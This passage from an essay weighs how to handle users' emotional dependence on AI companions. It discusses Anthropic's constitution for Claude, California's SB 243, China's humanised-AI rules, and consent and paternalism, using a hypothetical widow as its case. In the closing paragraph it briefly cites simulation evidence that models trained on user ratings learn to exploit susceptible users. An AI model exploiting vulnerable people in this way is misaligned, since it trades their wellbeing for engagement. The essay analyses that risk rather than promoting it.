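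In its current constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's interest. It describes acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and relying on Claude for it is fine. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

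This is close to a reflective preference and has the same weakness, because the widow's endorsement would rest on her mistake about her sister. Anthropic's wish for Claude to care about her other sources of support helps, since it doesn't depend on her endorsement. But Claude would have to bring up the sister without moralising, because Anthropic also considers moralising disrespectful.

Anthropic warns in the preface to Claude's constitution that Claude's behaviour may not always match the intentions set out there. At a Harvard event in September, Neerav Kingsland, of the company's internal think tank, likewise would not say that Claude follows the constitution all the time, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). In a post on how people use Claude for emotional conversations, Anthropic wrote that it didn't design Claude for emotional support. People still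 use it that way, and a thumbs-up can't show whether they would endorse their reliance.

### Rules in California and China

California's governor approved the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* in October 2025. The law covers chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship over several conversations. Most of its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, as Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains.

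This rule wouldn't apply to the widow, who is an adult and talks for an hour at a time. Even a teenager who talked to a chatbot for two hours every night would never receive a reminder. The rule addresses long sessions, but dependence can also grow from short daily ones.

An earlier draft went further, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It would have required reminders every three hours for all users, and made operators take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Neither Skadden nor the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists a duty to limit such encouragement among the enacted requirements. Operators will have to report each year how many users they referred to crisis services, but that number is a poor measure of dependence.

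China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, three months after five government agencies published them, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that were growing before the rules. Article 19 requires providers to offer convenient ways to exit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. This should help a user who wants to stop but keeps getting drawn back by the chatbot more than one who doesn't want to leave.

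Digital Policy Alert notes that Article 13 requires providers to promptly identify risks to users and respond to them. If those risks include dependence, a provider would have to look for signs of it in users' private conversations.

### Privacy, consent and paternalism

OpenAI's warnings about suicide and self-harm show what such monitoring involves. A model writes short notes about earlier conversations, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contain mistakes. Dependence develops over months, so notes used to detect it would have to be kept longer. They would also have to cover far more people, and a mistaken note that someone is becoming isolated could stay on her record for a long time.

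Asking the widow directly is less intrusive. A developer could also borrow the staged consent that Gebreegziabher and colleagues used in BITE. Their extension kept browsing history in the participant's own browser and asked to share it only after a relevant event, for a period shown on the screen. The widow's answers could likewise stay on her phone, and the developer could ask separately before using them for training or letting a clinician read a conversation. This would protect privacy but leave more answers missing, and people who refuse may differ from people who agree.

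Her consent also means little if she thinks she will lose the assistant by refusing. The developer should ask in the daytime and make clear that the conversations will continue whatever she answers. It should ask again after a few months, because someone who agreed in the week of the funeral may barely remember doing so.

The charge of paternalism applies more to some of these measures than to others. A developer that limits the widow to half an hour a night overrides her decision about her own evening. If it leaves her thumbs-up out of training, she loses nothing that night, because the rating would mainly have affected later versions of the assistant and other people's conversations. Her right to decide how to spend her evenings doesn't entitle her to shape the assistant for everyone through her ratings.

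Still, if developers excluded everything dependent users said, people who don't need assistants for comfort would be designing them for people who do. That would be unfair and would probably produce worse assistants. The check-ins, the goals and the answers of former users give people like the widow a say when they are better placed to judge.

The risk of training on ratings that reflect dependence is uncertain, since the evidence that models learn to exploit susceptible users comes from simulations. Leaving a small share of ratings out of training has few enough drawbacks that developers can do it without waiting for proof. Restricting someone's conversations could take away her only comfort in the evening, so it needs much stronger evidence. The month-long trials mostly involved people who were not recently bereaved, so a developer who relied on them to set the widow a nightly limit would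 be guessing.
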